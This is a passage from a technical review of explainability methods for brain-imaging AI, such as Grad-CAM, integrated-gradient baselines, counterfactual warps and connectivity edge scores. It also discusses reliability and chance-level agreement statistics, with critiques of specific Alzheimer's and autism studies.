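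The main difficulty with using Grad-CAM on brain images is its coarse resolution. Böhle and colleagues' network has three pooling steps that shrink the image by factors of 2, 3 and 2 before the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM applied to that layer would give one value about every 12 millimetres, which is too coarse to separate the hippocampus from the amygdala or from the fluid next to it. Earlier layers have a finer resolution, but they tend to respond to edges, and according to Munroe and colleagues, the Grad-CAM maps made from them do too.

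Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the network. It replaces a patch P of the scan, usually with a constant value, and records the drop in the output:

S_P = f(x) − f(x with P replaced).

Occlusion hides one patch of the brain image at a time and measures how much the network's output changes. The baseline is whatever values replace the hidden patch. Patches that are too large can leave the map without a meaningful interpretation, as happened in one Alzheimer's study that Munroe and colleagues reviewed. Occlusion can also miss redundant evidence. If a network can make the diagnosis from either hippocampus, hiding one changes the output little, so both get low scores.

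Unlike a grey square on a photograph, a blank patch in a brain scan can also have a medical meaning. Munroe and colleagues report the objection that such a patch can make a healthy brain look diseased. The researchers who raised this objection proposed the swap test, which pastes patches of a patient's scan, one at a time, into a healthy person's scan and measures the change in the network's output, averaged over several healthy people. The test uses real tissue instead of an empty patch, which is possible because software has aligned the scans.

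### Zero in a brain scan

In a T1-weighted scan, a black voxel doesn't mean that disease is absent. It can be air, background left by skull-stripping or a fault in the image, and the fluid in the ventricles is nearly black too. Black is therefore a less natural baseline for these scans than for photographs, where it can represent "nothing there". Researchers still use an all-zero (black) baseline. *An interpretable generative multimodal neuroimaging-genomics framework for decoding Alzheimer's disease* (2024), for example, describes a three-dimensional array of zeros as the neutral baseline for structural MRI.

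With this baseline, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) in integrated gradients is the voxel's brightness. If fluid has a brightness of 0.1 and grey matter 0.5, the grey matter gets five times the score for the same average gradient. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out that dark objects in photographs mostly fail to show up in the scores for this reason, and *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) makes the same point about lesions in images of diabetic eye disease.

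In Alzheimer's disease, a dark voxel that contains fluid where a healthy person would have tissue is direct evidence of atrophy. The zero baseline gives this voxel almost no score, but the remaining tissue beside it can get a high one. Because the hippocampus borders a ventricle, this bias alone could shift importance from the ventricle towards the hippocampus, where researchers hope to see it.

The meaning of a zero baseline also depends on preprocessing. Siegel and colleagues describe a pipeline that subtracts 232.55 from every voxel and divides the result by 414.41. A black voxel then becomes −0.56, and an input of zeros is a uniform grey block. If the preprocessing instead subtracted the average healthy scan, zero would mean the value expected in a healthy person, which is a good baseline. Two papers that both report a zero baseline may therefore have compared their scans with quite different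 things.

Blurred images and random noise are common substitutes. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, object that these, like black images, are far from anything the network saw in training, so the gradients along the path may be unreliable. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) notes that activity in a resting brain is rarely zero, and averages over baselines drawn from the dataset instead. These baselines come from the real brains of other people, so the difference between scan and baseline also includes anatomical differences unrelated to the disease. Siegel and colleagues used the population's average scan as the baseline for DeepLift, a related method, and acknowledge that such a choice is ad hoc.

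Geiger and colleagues propose that a better baseline should be a plausible medical image, close to the original, in which the network finds next to no evidence of the disease. For a patient with Alzheimer's disease, that would be a scan of the same person without the disease.

### Counterfactual scans

No such scan exists, so researchers have to generate one. This counterfactual image is a version of the original scan, changed as little as possible to get a different prediction. Researchers can use it as the baseline for integrated gradients, or take the difference between the two images as the explanation. The difference shows what would have to change in the scan for the network to change its diagnosis. *Brain-Atlas-Guided Generative Counterfactual Attention for Explainable Cognitive Decline Diagnosis Using Multimodal Connectomes* (2026) applies this approach to connections between regions.

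Many of these methods train a second network to generate the images. *Learn-Explain-Reinforce* (2021) did this with ADNI scans and could also generate intermediate steps from healthy through mild cognitive impairment to Alzheimer's disease. Generators are hard to train on three-dimensional scans, and their images are harder to interpret. A generator trained on patients' scans may reproduce typical Alzheimer's atrophy whether or not the diagnostic network depends on it.

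Peters, Lebrat and colleagues (2023), in *DBCE*, avoid the generator. Their method, Deformation Based Counterfactual Explainability, warps the person's own scan until the prediction changes. It lays a grid of control points over the scan, and moving a point drags the nearby tissue along smoothly. The diagnostic network's output runs from −1 to 1, and its sign gives the diagnosis. If T(x) is the warped scan, the method looks for the positions of the control points that minimise

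sign(f(x)) · f(T(x)) + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + λ₃R₃.

The first term pushes the output towards the other diagnosis. The other terms are penalties, whose weights λ the user chooses:

- R₁ grows when neighbouring control points move too differently, which would fold or tear the tissue.
- R₂ is the average size of the displacement, which keeps the warp small and limited to few places.
- R₃ penalises movement outside a chosen area, normally the brain.

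The method starts with no displacement, shifts the points slightly in the direction that reduces the total, warps the scan and runs the network again. It repeats this until the sign changes, which took 33 steps and about eight seconds on average. Subtracting the original scan from the warped one shows where tissue has shrunk or expanded. This map provides information that the other methods leave out, because a high gradient in the hippocampus does not show whether the network is responding to the region's size, shape or brightness.

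Peters and colleagues applied this to a network trained on ADNI scans. When they warped healthy people's scans towards Alzheimer's disease, the ventricles, the temporal cortex and the hippocampal area changed. Averaged over 235 people, the changes were mostly in the temporal lobes and around the ventricles.

This is better evidence about the network than a map that only looks right, because the prediction did change when the anatomy changed. But the method can only change shapes inside the brain, not scanner noise or the contrast between tissues. If a network relied mainly on one of those and only slightly on anatomy, the warp could still only change the prediction through anatomy, so the map would look anatomical too. The changed prediction shows that the network is sensitive to atrophy, but not that its normal predictions depend mainly on atrophy.

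In another experiment, Peters and colleagues restricted the warp to one atlas region at a time. Few of these warps changed the network's prediction from healthy to Alzheimer's disease. The network apparently combines evidence from several separate areas, which complicates the usual practice of scoring each region individually.

### From voxels to regions

To compare a map with Braak stages or regional volumes, researchers need one number per region. They first decide whether to keep the signs of the scores. If half the voxels in a region score +2 and half −2, the signed mean is 0 and the mean of the absolute values is 2. The signed mean describes the region's net effect on the output, while the absolute mean describes how strongly its voxels affect the output in either direction. But noise no longer cancels when absolute values are averaged. If a region's scores are pure noise with a mean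 of zero and a standard deviation of 1, their absolute values still average about 0.8.

Smoothing, which blends each voxel with its neighbours, can remove some of this noise, but only if it is done before taking absolute values. Siegel and colleagues took absolute values first and then smoothed over 4 millimetres. They smoothed to avoid penalising scores that fell just outside the target region, and the order matters little for that purpose.

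Maps from different people need a common scale before averaging, or the people with the largest scores dominate the result. Siegel and colleagues divided each map by its own 99th percentile, the value that only 1% of voxels exceed.

The last step is to summarise the voxel scores within each region. Suppose the hippocampus has 3,500 voxels, each with a relevance of 4, and the ventricles have 30,000 voxels with a mean relevance of 1. The relevance in the ventricles is confined to 3,000 voxels along the walls, which score 10 each.

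| Summary | Hippocampus | Ventricles | Higher rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 1 | Hippocampus |
| Sum | 14,000 | 30,000 | Ventricles |
| 99th percentile | 4 | 10 | Ventricles |

A researcher using the mean would report that the network relies mostly on the hippocampus, as expected in Alzheimer's disease. If they used the sum for the same map, they would instead report that it relies mostly on the ventricles, which also enlarge in normal ageing.

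The sum of a region's scores is the better measure of how much of the output comes from that region, provided that the method's scores add up to the output, as in layer-wise relevance propagation. However, the sum favours large regions. The mean measures how concentrated the relevance is, but it lowers the score of a large structure if the network uses only its edge. A high percentile detects such an edge but does not measure how far it extends. Siegel and colleagues used the 99th percentile to rank regions in their brain-age network. All three measures are defensible, so researchers should choose one before they see which region it ranks first.

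### Comparing patients with controls

In 2019, Böhle and colleagues tried several of these summaries on one network, providing an early template for region-level analysis. They used 969 ADNI scans from 193 patients and 151 healthy controls, and the network classified 88% of the test scans correctly. They made maps with layer-wise relevance propagation and with guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass through the network.

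Böhle and colleagues calculated three numbers for each region. The first, the sum of the relevance in the region, largely followed the region's size. The second, the mean, corrects for size, and they call it relevance density. The third, the gain, divides a person's sum in a region by the average sum among controls, because healthy people's scans also get some relevance for Alzheimer's disease. The gain was highest in parts of the temporal lobe, including the hippocampus, the amygdala and the transverse temporal gyrus. Böhle and colleagues consider this a good match with the literature. It is a good match at the level of the lobe, but the transverse temporal gyrus contains the primary auditory cortex, and in Braak's scheme the disease reaches the primary sensory areas last.

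With layer-wise relevance propagation, patients had much higher scores than controls. With guided backpropagation, the two groups overlapped heavily, and in some regions, including the cerebellum, the summed score was higher in controls. Böhle and colleagues conclude that relevance propagation produces a map specific to Alzheimer's disease, whereas guided backpropagation shows where the network is sensitive in general.

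Much of that contrast follows from the conservation rule, which also raised the whole-brain totals of people rated as ill in Dyrba and colleagues' maps. If a patient scores 0.9 and the average control 0.1, the patient's map contains nine times as much relevance. The gain would be 9 in every region even if the pattern were identical in everyone. Dividing each map by its total before comparing the groups would isolate the informative quantity, which is how far a region's gain exceeds that of the whole brain.

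The gain is also unstable when controls have almost no relevance in a region, because its denominator is then tiny. Böhle and colleagues repeated the analysis with different values of β between 0 and 1 and compared the ten highest-ranking regions. The lists agreed best for the sum and less well for the mean. The lists for the gain changed considerably between distant values of β.

Böhle and colleagues' comparison with hippocampal volume is less open to the objection about total relevance, because it included only patients whom the network had classified correctly and who therefore all had fairly high scores. Among these patients, relevance in the hippocampus correlated with hippocampal volume at −0.56, while guided backpropagation showed no clear relationship (0.10). The correlation weakened to −0.36 at β = 1. They take this to suggest that values of β near 0 are neurobiologically more meaningful.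 They may be right, but they are judging a setting of the explanation method by how well its maps agree with known atrophy.

Böhle and colleagues also compared two patients whom the network had classified as ill with more than 90% confidence, chosen because their maps differed most. In one, relevance was concentrated in the hippocampus, the entorhinal area and other parts of the temporal lobe. In the other, it was mainly in the frontal lobe and the superior temporal gyrus. They suggest that such differences might reflect subtypes or stages of the disease.

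## Importance scores for connections between regions

The input to functional MRI models is often a connectivity matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of brain regions is connected, instead of an image. Each importance score therefore applies to a pair of regions rather than a single location. These scores are harder to compare with known biology than a map that highlights the hippocampus. A matrix can have many times more entries than the study has participants, and the scores can change substantially when researchers train the same type of model on different people.

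### From a scan to a connectivity matrix

Kassraian-Fard, Matthis and colleagues (2016), in *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, followed the usual steps with scans from the Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange (ABIDE), a public collection from many sites. Participants rested in the scanner without a task. After cleaning, each scan had about 50,000 voxels, each with a record of its activity over time. The researchers averaged these records within each of 200 atlas regions, calculated the correlation r between every pair of regions, and applied Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which spreads out values close to 1 and −1.

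The result is a table with 200 rows and 200 columns. The correlation of region A with region B equals the correlation of B with A, and a region's correlation with itself is uninformative, which leaves 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 distinct values. In graph terms, the regions are nodes and the connections are edges.

A structural matrix comes from diffusion MRI, which measures how water moves along nerve fibres. Software traces the likely fibre tracts, and the value of an edge is often the number of fibres traced between two regions. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) notes that functional and structural connectivity can differ. Two regions can be strongly correlated without a direct tract between them, for instance because a third region drives both. A functional edge can't show where an abnormality is, because a change in one region's activity can change all 199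 of its edges.

The same survey warns that researchers can define regions and discard weak connections in many ways, and that testing these options against the diagnosis inflates a model's apparent performance. The options also change how many connections there are to score. An atlas of 116 regions gives 6,670 connections, and one of 376 gives 70,500.

### Scoring edges and regions

The simplest case is a linear model. If cᵢⱼ is the strength of the edge between regions i and j, the output is

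f = b + Σ wᵢⱼcᵢⱼ,

and the weight wᵢⱼ serves as the importance score. It is also the gradient, and so a measure of sensitivity.

BrainNetCNN, which Kawahara and colleagues published in 2017, adapted convolutional networks to connectivity matrices. It uses cross-shaped filters, which combine all the edges that share a region with a given edge. Small square filters suit these matrices poorly because the order of the regions is arbitrary and neighbouring cells may be unrelated. Later layers reduce the edges to one value per region, then combine those values into a prediction. Kawahara and colleagues predicted the development of preterm infants from structural connectivity matrices and used gradients to find the important edges.

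Graph neural networks give each region a list of features, often its own row of the connectivity matrix. Each layer updates the list by mixing in the features of connected regions:

hᵢ′ = φ(Σⱼ AᵢⱼWhⱼ),

where hⱼ holds the features of region j, Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the edge, W is a table of learned weights that all regions share, and φ is a simple nonlinear function. If the features are rows of the same matrix that supplies A, every correlation enters the model twice. An explanation that scores only A then misses one of the two routes by which an edge can affect the prediction.

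One way to score the edges in A is to learn a mask M, a table of the same size whose entries multiply the edges during training. *Integrated Brain Connectivity Analysis with fMRI, DTI, and sMRI* (2024) learns one symmetric, non-negative mask for all participants and all three types of scan. A shared mask can't explain why the model diagnosed one person and not another. *Decoding Functional Networks for Visual Categories via GNNs* (2026) therefore combines a shared mask with gradient times input, calculated separately for each category the model distinguishes. A mask value, like a gradient, is closer to measuring how sensitive the model's output is to an edge than how much the edge contributed to that output.

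Masks can also differ between people. In *Spatio-Temporal Graph Deep Learning with Stochastic Differential Equations* (2025), which models the progression of Alzheimer's disease, the importance of an edge is

Pᵢⱼ = σ(vᵀ[xᵢ ⊙ pᵢ ‖ xⱼ ⊙ pⱼ]).

The features x of the two regions, each multiplied by its own learned importance p, go into one list. The model takes a weighted sum of the list, and σ scales the result to between 0 and 1. The formula does not include the strength of the edge, so a high score can mean that the two regions have certain features, even if the connection between them is normal.

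During each prediction, a graph attention model computes how much each region draws on each of its neighbours. The attention weights a region gives its neighbours add up to 1, so they average 0.2 for a region with five neighbours and 0.02 for one with fifty. Differences in these weights between regions therefore partly reflect how many neighbours each region has. *GAT-LI*, a graph attention model for ABIDE, used a separate method called GNNExplainer, which learns a mask for a model after training. *Beyond Anatomy* (2026), which also applies GNNExplainer to autism, warns that researchers need to test such masks for stability and fidelity before treating them as reliable explanations.

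BrainGNN, published by Li and colleagues in 2021, scores brain regions instead of the connections between them. Its pooling layers score each region and keep only the highest-scoring ones. An extra term in the training objective encourages similar scores for people with the same diagnosis. This term produces some of the agreement between patients, so it would be a mistake to count that agreement as evidence that the disease affects them all in the same way.

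Researchers who start with edge scores usually convert them into region scores, for example by summing the absolute scores of all edges that touch a region. The choice of baseline matters, as it does for images. A correlation of zero can be a poor baseline because activity in the left and right visual cortex normally fluctuates together, so a zero between them would be a striking abnormality. *NormMoX* (2026) first expresses each measurement as a deviation from the typical brain, which makes zero a sensible baseline for integrated gradients.

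### How reliable edge scores are

Tian and Zalesky (2021), in *Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity*, tested whether models trained on two different groups of people produce the same edge scores. They used 958 healthy young adults from the Human Connectome Project, each with about an hour of functional MRI and 70,500 edges. They drew 400 unrelated people, split them into halves of 200, trained a linear model on each half and compared the two sets of weights. They repeated this 100 times. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which here equals the ordinary correlation between the two sets of weights because they standardised both first.

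The table shows the averages for ridge regression, a linear model that penalises large weights. Accuracy is the correlation between predicted and actual values in the half not used to train the model. The last column uses the Haufe transformation, which replaces an edge's weight with the covariance between that edge and the model's prediction.

| Predicted trait | Accuracy | ICC of the weights | ICC after the Haufe transformation |
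|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Crystallised intelligence | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Overall cognition | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Sex | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.53 |

Even for sex, which the model predicted well, the raw weights from the two halves correlated at only 0.34. The transformed scores agreed better on average, but their agreement varied widely from split to split, with a standard deviation of 0.32 for sex.

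Earlier studies had reported much higher reliability. Tian and Zalesky reproduced this by comparing weights between cross-validation folds, which gave an ICC above 0.98. In tenfold cross-validation, each model trains on nine tenths of the people, and any two models share eight ninths of their training data, so their weights can hardly differ. Retraining on the same people gave an ICC above 0.99, so random variation in the fitting did not explain the lower reliability.

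Chen, Ooi and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, repeated the test with far more people. They used the connections among 419 regions to predict 36 measures of cognition, personality and mental health in 5,260 unrelated children from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study. They grouped the scanning sites into ten clusters and split the clusters into two sets of five in all 126 possible ways, so the two halves never shared a site. With about 2,600 children per half, the transformed scores had an average ICC of 0.75 for cognition, 0.57 for personality and 0.53 for mental health, but the raw weights remained unreliable.

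Chen and colleagues also found that the measures they could predict more accurately had more reliable scores. For one type of model, accuracy correlated with reliability at 0.97 for raw weights and 0.78 for transformed ones. This is a concern for autism, which models of functional connectivity predict only moderately well. ABIDE has about a thousand usable participants, and *Bias, Measurement Error, and Double-Dipping* (2026) puts the typical scan at five to eight minutes. Tian and Zalesky caution that their results may not carry over to diagnoses, but I would be surprised if short scans of fewer people gave more reliable scores.

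Chen and colleagues prove that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for low error in importance scores. For example, a method that always picked the same wrong edges would be perfectly reliable.

Later studies have often used easier tests than comparing separate groups. *Learning Multi-Scale Hypergraph for High-Order Brain Connectivity Analysis* (2026) trained a model repeatedly from different random starting points, on ADNI and on a Parkinson's cohort. The region rankings agreed well, with a Kendall's W (where 1 is perfect agreement) above 0.80 and 0.70 respectively, and the paper cites this as support for the scores' "biological reliability". But changing the starting point does not test whether the rankings hold in new patients. Tian and Zalesky's weights were almost identical after retraining on the same people but barely correlated between different people.

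*Task-guided generative adversarial networks for synthesizing and augmenting structural connectivity matrices* obtained more stable edge weights by adding artificial matrices to the training data. The paper repeats the warning that stable weights are not necessarily correct. The artificial matrices derive from the original participants' data, so they can make the weights more stable without adding independent evidence about the brain.

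### Why accuracy is steadier than the scores

Suppose two edges, a and b, are almost perfectly correlated. Models that compute 2a, 2b and a + b then make nearly the same predictions, but the edges' importance scores differ greatly between the models. Small differences in the training data can determine which of these models training produces.

Tian and Zalesky's results fit this account. The lasso, a linear method that sets most weights to zero, tends to keep one of several similar edges and drop the rest, while ridge regression spreads the weight among them. The two methods predicted crystallised intelligence almost equally well (0.29 and 0.32), but the ICC of the weights was 0.04 for the lasso and 0.15 for ridge regression.

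Having more edges than people makes this worse. With 200 people and 70,500 edges, there are at least 70,300 independent ways to change the weights without changing the prediction for anyone in the training data. The penalty on large weights selects one set of weights, which depends on the sample. Predictions for new people are affected less, because connectivity varies mostly along a few patterns that many edges share. *It's the Geometry, Not the Model* (2026) links classification performance in ABIDE and two other datasets to this kind of low-dimensional structure.

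The explanation method can add differences of its own. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) compared four methods on artificial graphs with a known signal. The models classified every test case correctly, so any differences in how well the methods found the signal came from the methods. (The paper is about gene and protein networks, but the graph models are of the same general kind.)

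### Pooling edges into brain networks

Researchers can reduce the noise by pooling edges into brain networks, large sets of regions whose activity tends to rise and fall together. If k edges have the same true importance and independent errors, and r is the reliability of a single edge's score, their average has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.11 and k = 100, this gives 0.93. The real gain is usually much smaller, because edges that share a region also share its errors, and edges within a brain network can differ in importance. When Tian and Zalesky reduced the number of nodes from 300 to 15 and trained new models, the ICC for cognition rose from below 0.1 to just above 0.3, and accuracy fell by 9% to 45%. Summing the weights for each region did not solve the problem either. In a representative pair of halves, the Haufe-transformed weights for fluid intelligence were positive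 in the temporal cortex in one half, but more positive in the prefrontal cortex and striatum in the other.

Pooling also makes the finding less specific. Seven brain networks have only 28 possible pairings, including each network with itself, and a high score for one pairing can come from a few of its edges or from all of them.

Large brain networks also have an advantage when importance is measured by deleting edges. Among 200 regions, a network of 40 regions touches 7,180 edges and one of 15 touches 2,880, so deleting the larger one removes about two and a half times as much of the input. *How Reliable Is Individualized Functional-Network Attribution in Resting-State fMRI Cognitive Prediction* (2026) measures the importance of each of seven brain networks this way, then tests whether the ranking follows the number of edges deleted. Network sizes are the same at every visit, so a ranking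 that only reflected size would look highly reliable.

### Matching a large brain network by chance

The best-known brain network is the default mode network, which is more active when people rest than when they concentrate on an outside task. It includes parts of the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes, and researchers have linked it to Alzheimer's disease, autism, schizophrenia and depression, among others. A researcher who finds its connections among the important edges can nearly always cite a paper to support the result.

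Suppose the default mode network contains 40 of the 200 regions. The other 160 regions have 160 × 159 / 2 = 12,720 edges among themselves, so 63.9% of all edges do not touch the network. If a model's ten highest-scoring edges were drawn at random, the probability that at least one touched it would be 1 − 0.639¹⁰, or about 98.9%. On average, 3.6 of the ten would touch it. At least seven would have to touch it for the result to fall below the usual 5% threshold.

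If both ends of an edge must lie inside the default mode network, only 780 edges qualify, and the probability that at least one is in the top ten by chance falls to 33%. Accepting more brain networks makes a chance match more likely. If a researcher would accept an edge with at least one end in any of three networks that together cover half the regions, ten random edges would fail to include a match only about once in a million draws.

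The calculation treats the ten edges as independent, but in real scores they rarely are. With independent edges, all ten would touch the default mode network about once in 27,000 draws. Suppose instead that all ten share one region because the model relies on that region's activity. A randomly chosen region has a 20% chance of belonging to the network, and if it does, all ten edges touch the network, so even ten out of ten can be weak evidence.

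### An autism study that compared its regions with the literature

In *Explainable AI for Autism Diagnosis*, Vidya, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tried to address the common criticisms that researchers in such studies pick an explanation method without testing it and do not compare its results with neuroscience. A revised version appeared in 2025 as *Identification of critical brain regions for autism diagnosis from fMRI data*.

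They used ABIDE scans from 408 autistic people and 476 controls, after excluding those who had moved their heads too much. With 116 regions, each person had 6,670 edges. A selection algorithm, which repeatedly trains a linear classifier and discards the least useful edges, reduced these to 1,000. The main model compressed the 1,000 values to 500 and then to 100 before classifying the person. Its accuracy was 98.2%.

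To choose an explanation method, the researchers ranked the edges with seven different methods. For each ranking, they set the top edges to zero, from the top 1% up to the top 99%, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy fell. Accuracy fell most steeply with integrated gradients, while LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions for altered inputs, did little better than a random ranking. This test is a reasonable way to choose a method without looking at the regions it highlights. But because the model is retrained, the test shows whether the edges carry information about the diagnosis, not whether the original model used that information.

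They then counted how often each region appeared among the top edges in three versions of the data, each produced with different preprocessing software. The calcarine sulcus, which contains the primary visual cortex, appeared most often in all three. The researchers found support for this result in a study of gene expression, work on motion perception and brain rhythms, a twin study of connectivity, and research on eye movements. They call the agreement "strong validation that our model captured genuine neurobiological markers of ASD" (autism spectrum disorder).

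The visual regions take up 14 of the 36 places in the three lists of top regions, whereas random lists would contain about four. But the three versions come from the same scans of the same people, so they can share the same sampling errors.

The accuracy is a bigger concern. Kassraian-Fard and colleagues reached 60% to 70% with standard classifiers, and *SPD-MetaFormer is what you need for small-data brain decoding* (2026) reported 71.8% on 1,035 ABIDE participants, the highest among the methods it compared. Vidya and colleagues note that earlier deep-learning models reached at most 66.8% when they used all the edges. Discarding edges would have to explain most of a jump of about 30 points.

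Another possible explanation is data leakage. The selection algorithm uses the diagnoses, and neither version of the paper states that the researchers repeated the selection within each training set. If they ran it once on all 884 people, it favoured edges that happened to fit the test participants too. Kassraian-Fard and colleagues warn that feature selection requires nested cross-validation for this reason, and *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* (Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues, 2024) documents the general problem. A leak would also affect the importance scores, because a region could rank highly just by having many edges that survived the selection.

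The comparison with the literature can't settle the matter, because a different result could also have passed it. The 2024 version's background on the biology of autism mentions the frontal and temporal cortex, the amygdala, the cerebellum, and the default mode and salience networks, but not the visual cortex. The 2025 version adds the primary visual cortex, citing the same gene-expression study that it later uses to validate the result. The cerebellum also appears in all three lists of top regions, so if it had ranked first, the original background would have supported that result.

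The match is also only between region names. Abnormal gene expression in the visual cortex does not predict which of its 115 edges should differ in autism, or whether they should be stronger or weaker. Vidya and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not show the direction either. Even the names are matched loosely. The researchers list the thalamus under the Brodmann areas of the auditory cortex because part of it projects there, and they count all three versions as agreeing on the angular gyrus, although one has it on the right side of the brain and two on the left.

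## Measuring agreement and choosing a null comparison

Calculating how closely an importance map agrees with a reference map is a stricter check than matching region names, but the number means little by itself. Any two brain maps tend to agree somewhat, because both are zero outside the brain, follow the same anatomy and vary smoothly across space. Researchers therefore need a null comparison, which is the agreement between the reference map and a map that can't contain the explanation they are looking for, such as one from an untrained network.

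### Four statistics

The Dice overlap compares two masks, which are maps where every voxel is either in or out. Researchers make a mask by choosing a threshold and keeping the voxels above it. If the masks contain A and B voxels and share C of them,

Dice = 2C / (A + B).

The Dice overlap of two masks is 0 if they share no voxels and 1 if they are identical. Masks of 60,000 and 40,000 voxels that share 25,000 have a Dice overlap of 0.5.

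Dice depends heavily on size. An importance mask three times as large as the reference can't score above 0.5, even if it contains the whole reference. Small errors of position also lower Dice more for small structures. If a structure is 10 millimetres thick and the importance map marks the same shape 5 millimetres to one side, Dice is 0.5. For a structure 50 millimetres thick, the same error gives a Dice of 0.9. This makes Dice a harsh measure for the hippocampus, particularly if the explanation method puts its scores on the border of the structure.

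Normalised cross-correlation avoids the threshold. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient, calculated over voxels:

nCC = Σ(rᵢ − r̄)(gᵢ − ḡ) / √(Σ(rᵢ − r̄)² · Σ(gᵢ − ḡ)²),

where rᵢ is the importance of voxel i, gᵢ is its value in the reference map, and r̄ and ḡ are the averages. Smoothing still affects it. Suppose an importance map consists of the reference pattern plus random noise of equal variance. Its correlation with the reference is 0.71. If smoothing halves the standard deviation of the noise and leaves the pattern intact, the correlation rises to 0.89, although nothing about the network has changed.

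The correlation between two maps also depends on which voxels are included. For example, two maps might be uncorrelated inside the brain, where each has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and both be zero everywhere else. If the brain fills a quarter of the image, their correlation over the whole image is 0.43.

Researchers who have one score per region can use a rank correlation. They rank the regions by importance and by the reference, and if no regions tie, the correlation is

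ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of region i and n is the number of regions. One extreme score can't dominate the result, and moderate smoothing rarely changes it much. But sums over voxels favour large regions, so two maps summed in this way can agree because of region size alone. A small number of regions also leaves a lot of room for chance. With one score for each of the six Braak stages, only a rank correlation of about 0.89 or more is significant at the usual 5% level.

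Enrichment compares mean importance inside the reference area with mean importance outside it, as a ratio or a difference. The importance map needs no threshold, but the reference does. Enrichment doesn't show how much of the reference the map covers. If voxels outside the reference score 1 on average, the ratio is 3 whether every voxel inside scores 3 or a tenth of them score 21 and the rest score 1.

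### What unrelated masks score

For Dice, the chance level is easy to calculate. Suppose one mask covers a share p of the brain's voxels and the other a share q, and their positions are unrelated. A voxel then has a probability of pq of being in both, so the expected overlap is about

Dice = 2pq / (p + q).

Two masks that each cover 5% of the brain would score 0.05. If one covers 5% and the other 15%, they would score 0.075.

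This chance level rises if both masks can only lie in grey matter, as is common with references from voxel-based morphometry. If grey matter makes up a share g of the brain, the expected overlap is 2pq / (g(p + q)). With g at one half, the expected overlap of the two 5% masks rises from 0.05 to 0.10. This increase is unrelated to the disease, so researchers should compute the chance level over only the tissue where the masks can lie.

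Searching for the best threshold raises the chance level further. For an uninformative map, the expected overlap grows with p, so it is highest when the threshold selects all the searched tissue. The expected overlap is then 2q / (1 + q), which is 0.18 for a reference that covers 10% of the searched tissue and 0.33 for one that covers 20%.

### The best of 850 overlaps

Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns*, replaced the usual visual check with a Dice overlap. They used grey-matter images from 502 ADNI participants, 250 with Alzheimer's disease and 252 healthy controls. They trained 32 versions of a convolutional network and kept the most accurate one, which classified 87% of the test scans correctly. They then mapped each test scan with integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and guided Grad-CAM, and averaged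 the 502 maps for each method. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies an enlarged Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to get finer detail. For comparison, they also mapped the weights of a linear support vector machine, which had an accuracy of 81%.

The reference was an activation likelihood estimation map from 77 non-ADNI morphometry studies with 3,817 participants and 773 reported peaks. To compare an importance map with it, Wang and colleagues took absolute values and tried 17 levels of smoothing, from none to 32 millimetres. They applied 50 thresholds at each level, producing 850 masks per method, and reported the highest Dice overlap.

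Wang and colleagues ran this search because the meta-analysis and the original studies had each added some blur to the reference, and nobody knows exactly how much. A sharp importance map would score badly against that reference even if it marked the right places. They acknowledge that this kind of search is uncommon.

They also tested the methods on simulated data with a known right answer. They brightened the hippocampus in half of 10,000 noisy images and trained new, smaller networks to detect the change. In one version all the images came from a single healthy brain, and in the other they came from 250. The table shows the best overlap in each case.

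| Map | Meta-analysis | Smoothing used for the meta-analysis | Simulation, one brain | Simulation, 250 brains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.550 | 4 mm | 0.703 | 0.804 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.540 | 8 mm | 0.593 | 0.763 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.502 | 7 mm | 0.581 | 0.766 |
| Linear classifier | 0.479 | 12 mm | 0.694 | 0.744 |

The overlaps with the meta-analysis are almost certainly better than the simple chance level given by the formula. An uninformative map would reach 0.55 after the same search over thresholds only if the reference covered about 38% of the searched tissue, but Wang and colleagues describe the affected regions as a very small part of the brain.

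It is harder to say how much better than chance the methods perform. Searching 850 masks gives them an advantage, though a smaller one than 850 independent attempts would, because many of the masks are nearly identical. Smoothing alone raised the linear classifier's overlap by more than 0.3, so its unsmoothed map scored below 0.18. For the three network methods, the choice of smoothing changed the overlap by up to 0.16 to 0.19. These effects are far larger than the 0.01 gap between integrated gradients and guided Grad-CAM.

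Integrated gradients also came first in both simulations, which supports its place at the top of the ranking, but the simulations don't support the rest of the order. In the images from one brain, the linear classifier came a close second, although it was less accurate than the network that the other maps explained.

The linear classifier's score also depends on how researchers turn the model into a map. A later conference abstract, *Quantifying Deep Learning Interpretability in Alzheimer's Disease Research* (Wang, Honnorat and colleagues, 2025), gave the same figures for the three network methods but 0.363 for the linear model. It used the linear model's "activation patterns", a term that usually refers to weights after the Haufe transformation. Integrated gradients therefore leads the linear model by either 0.07 or 0.19, depending on the map. The lower score is a little surprising, because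 transformed weights are closer to what morphometry measures, which is how strongly each voxel differs between the groups.

The linear model is a useful comparison, but not a null one, because it also learned to recognise Alzheimer's disease. A null comparison needs the best of 850 overlaps from a network that never learned to recognise the disease, and that figure is missing.

### Networks that never learned dementia

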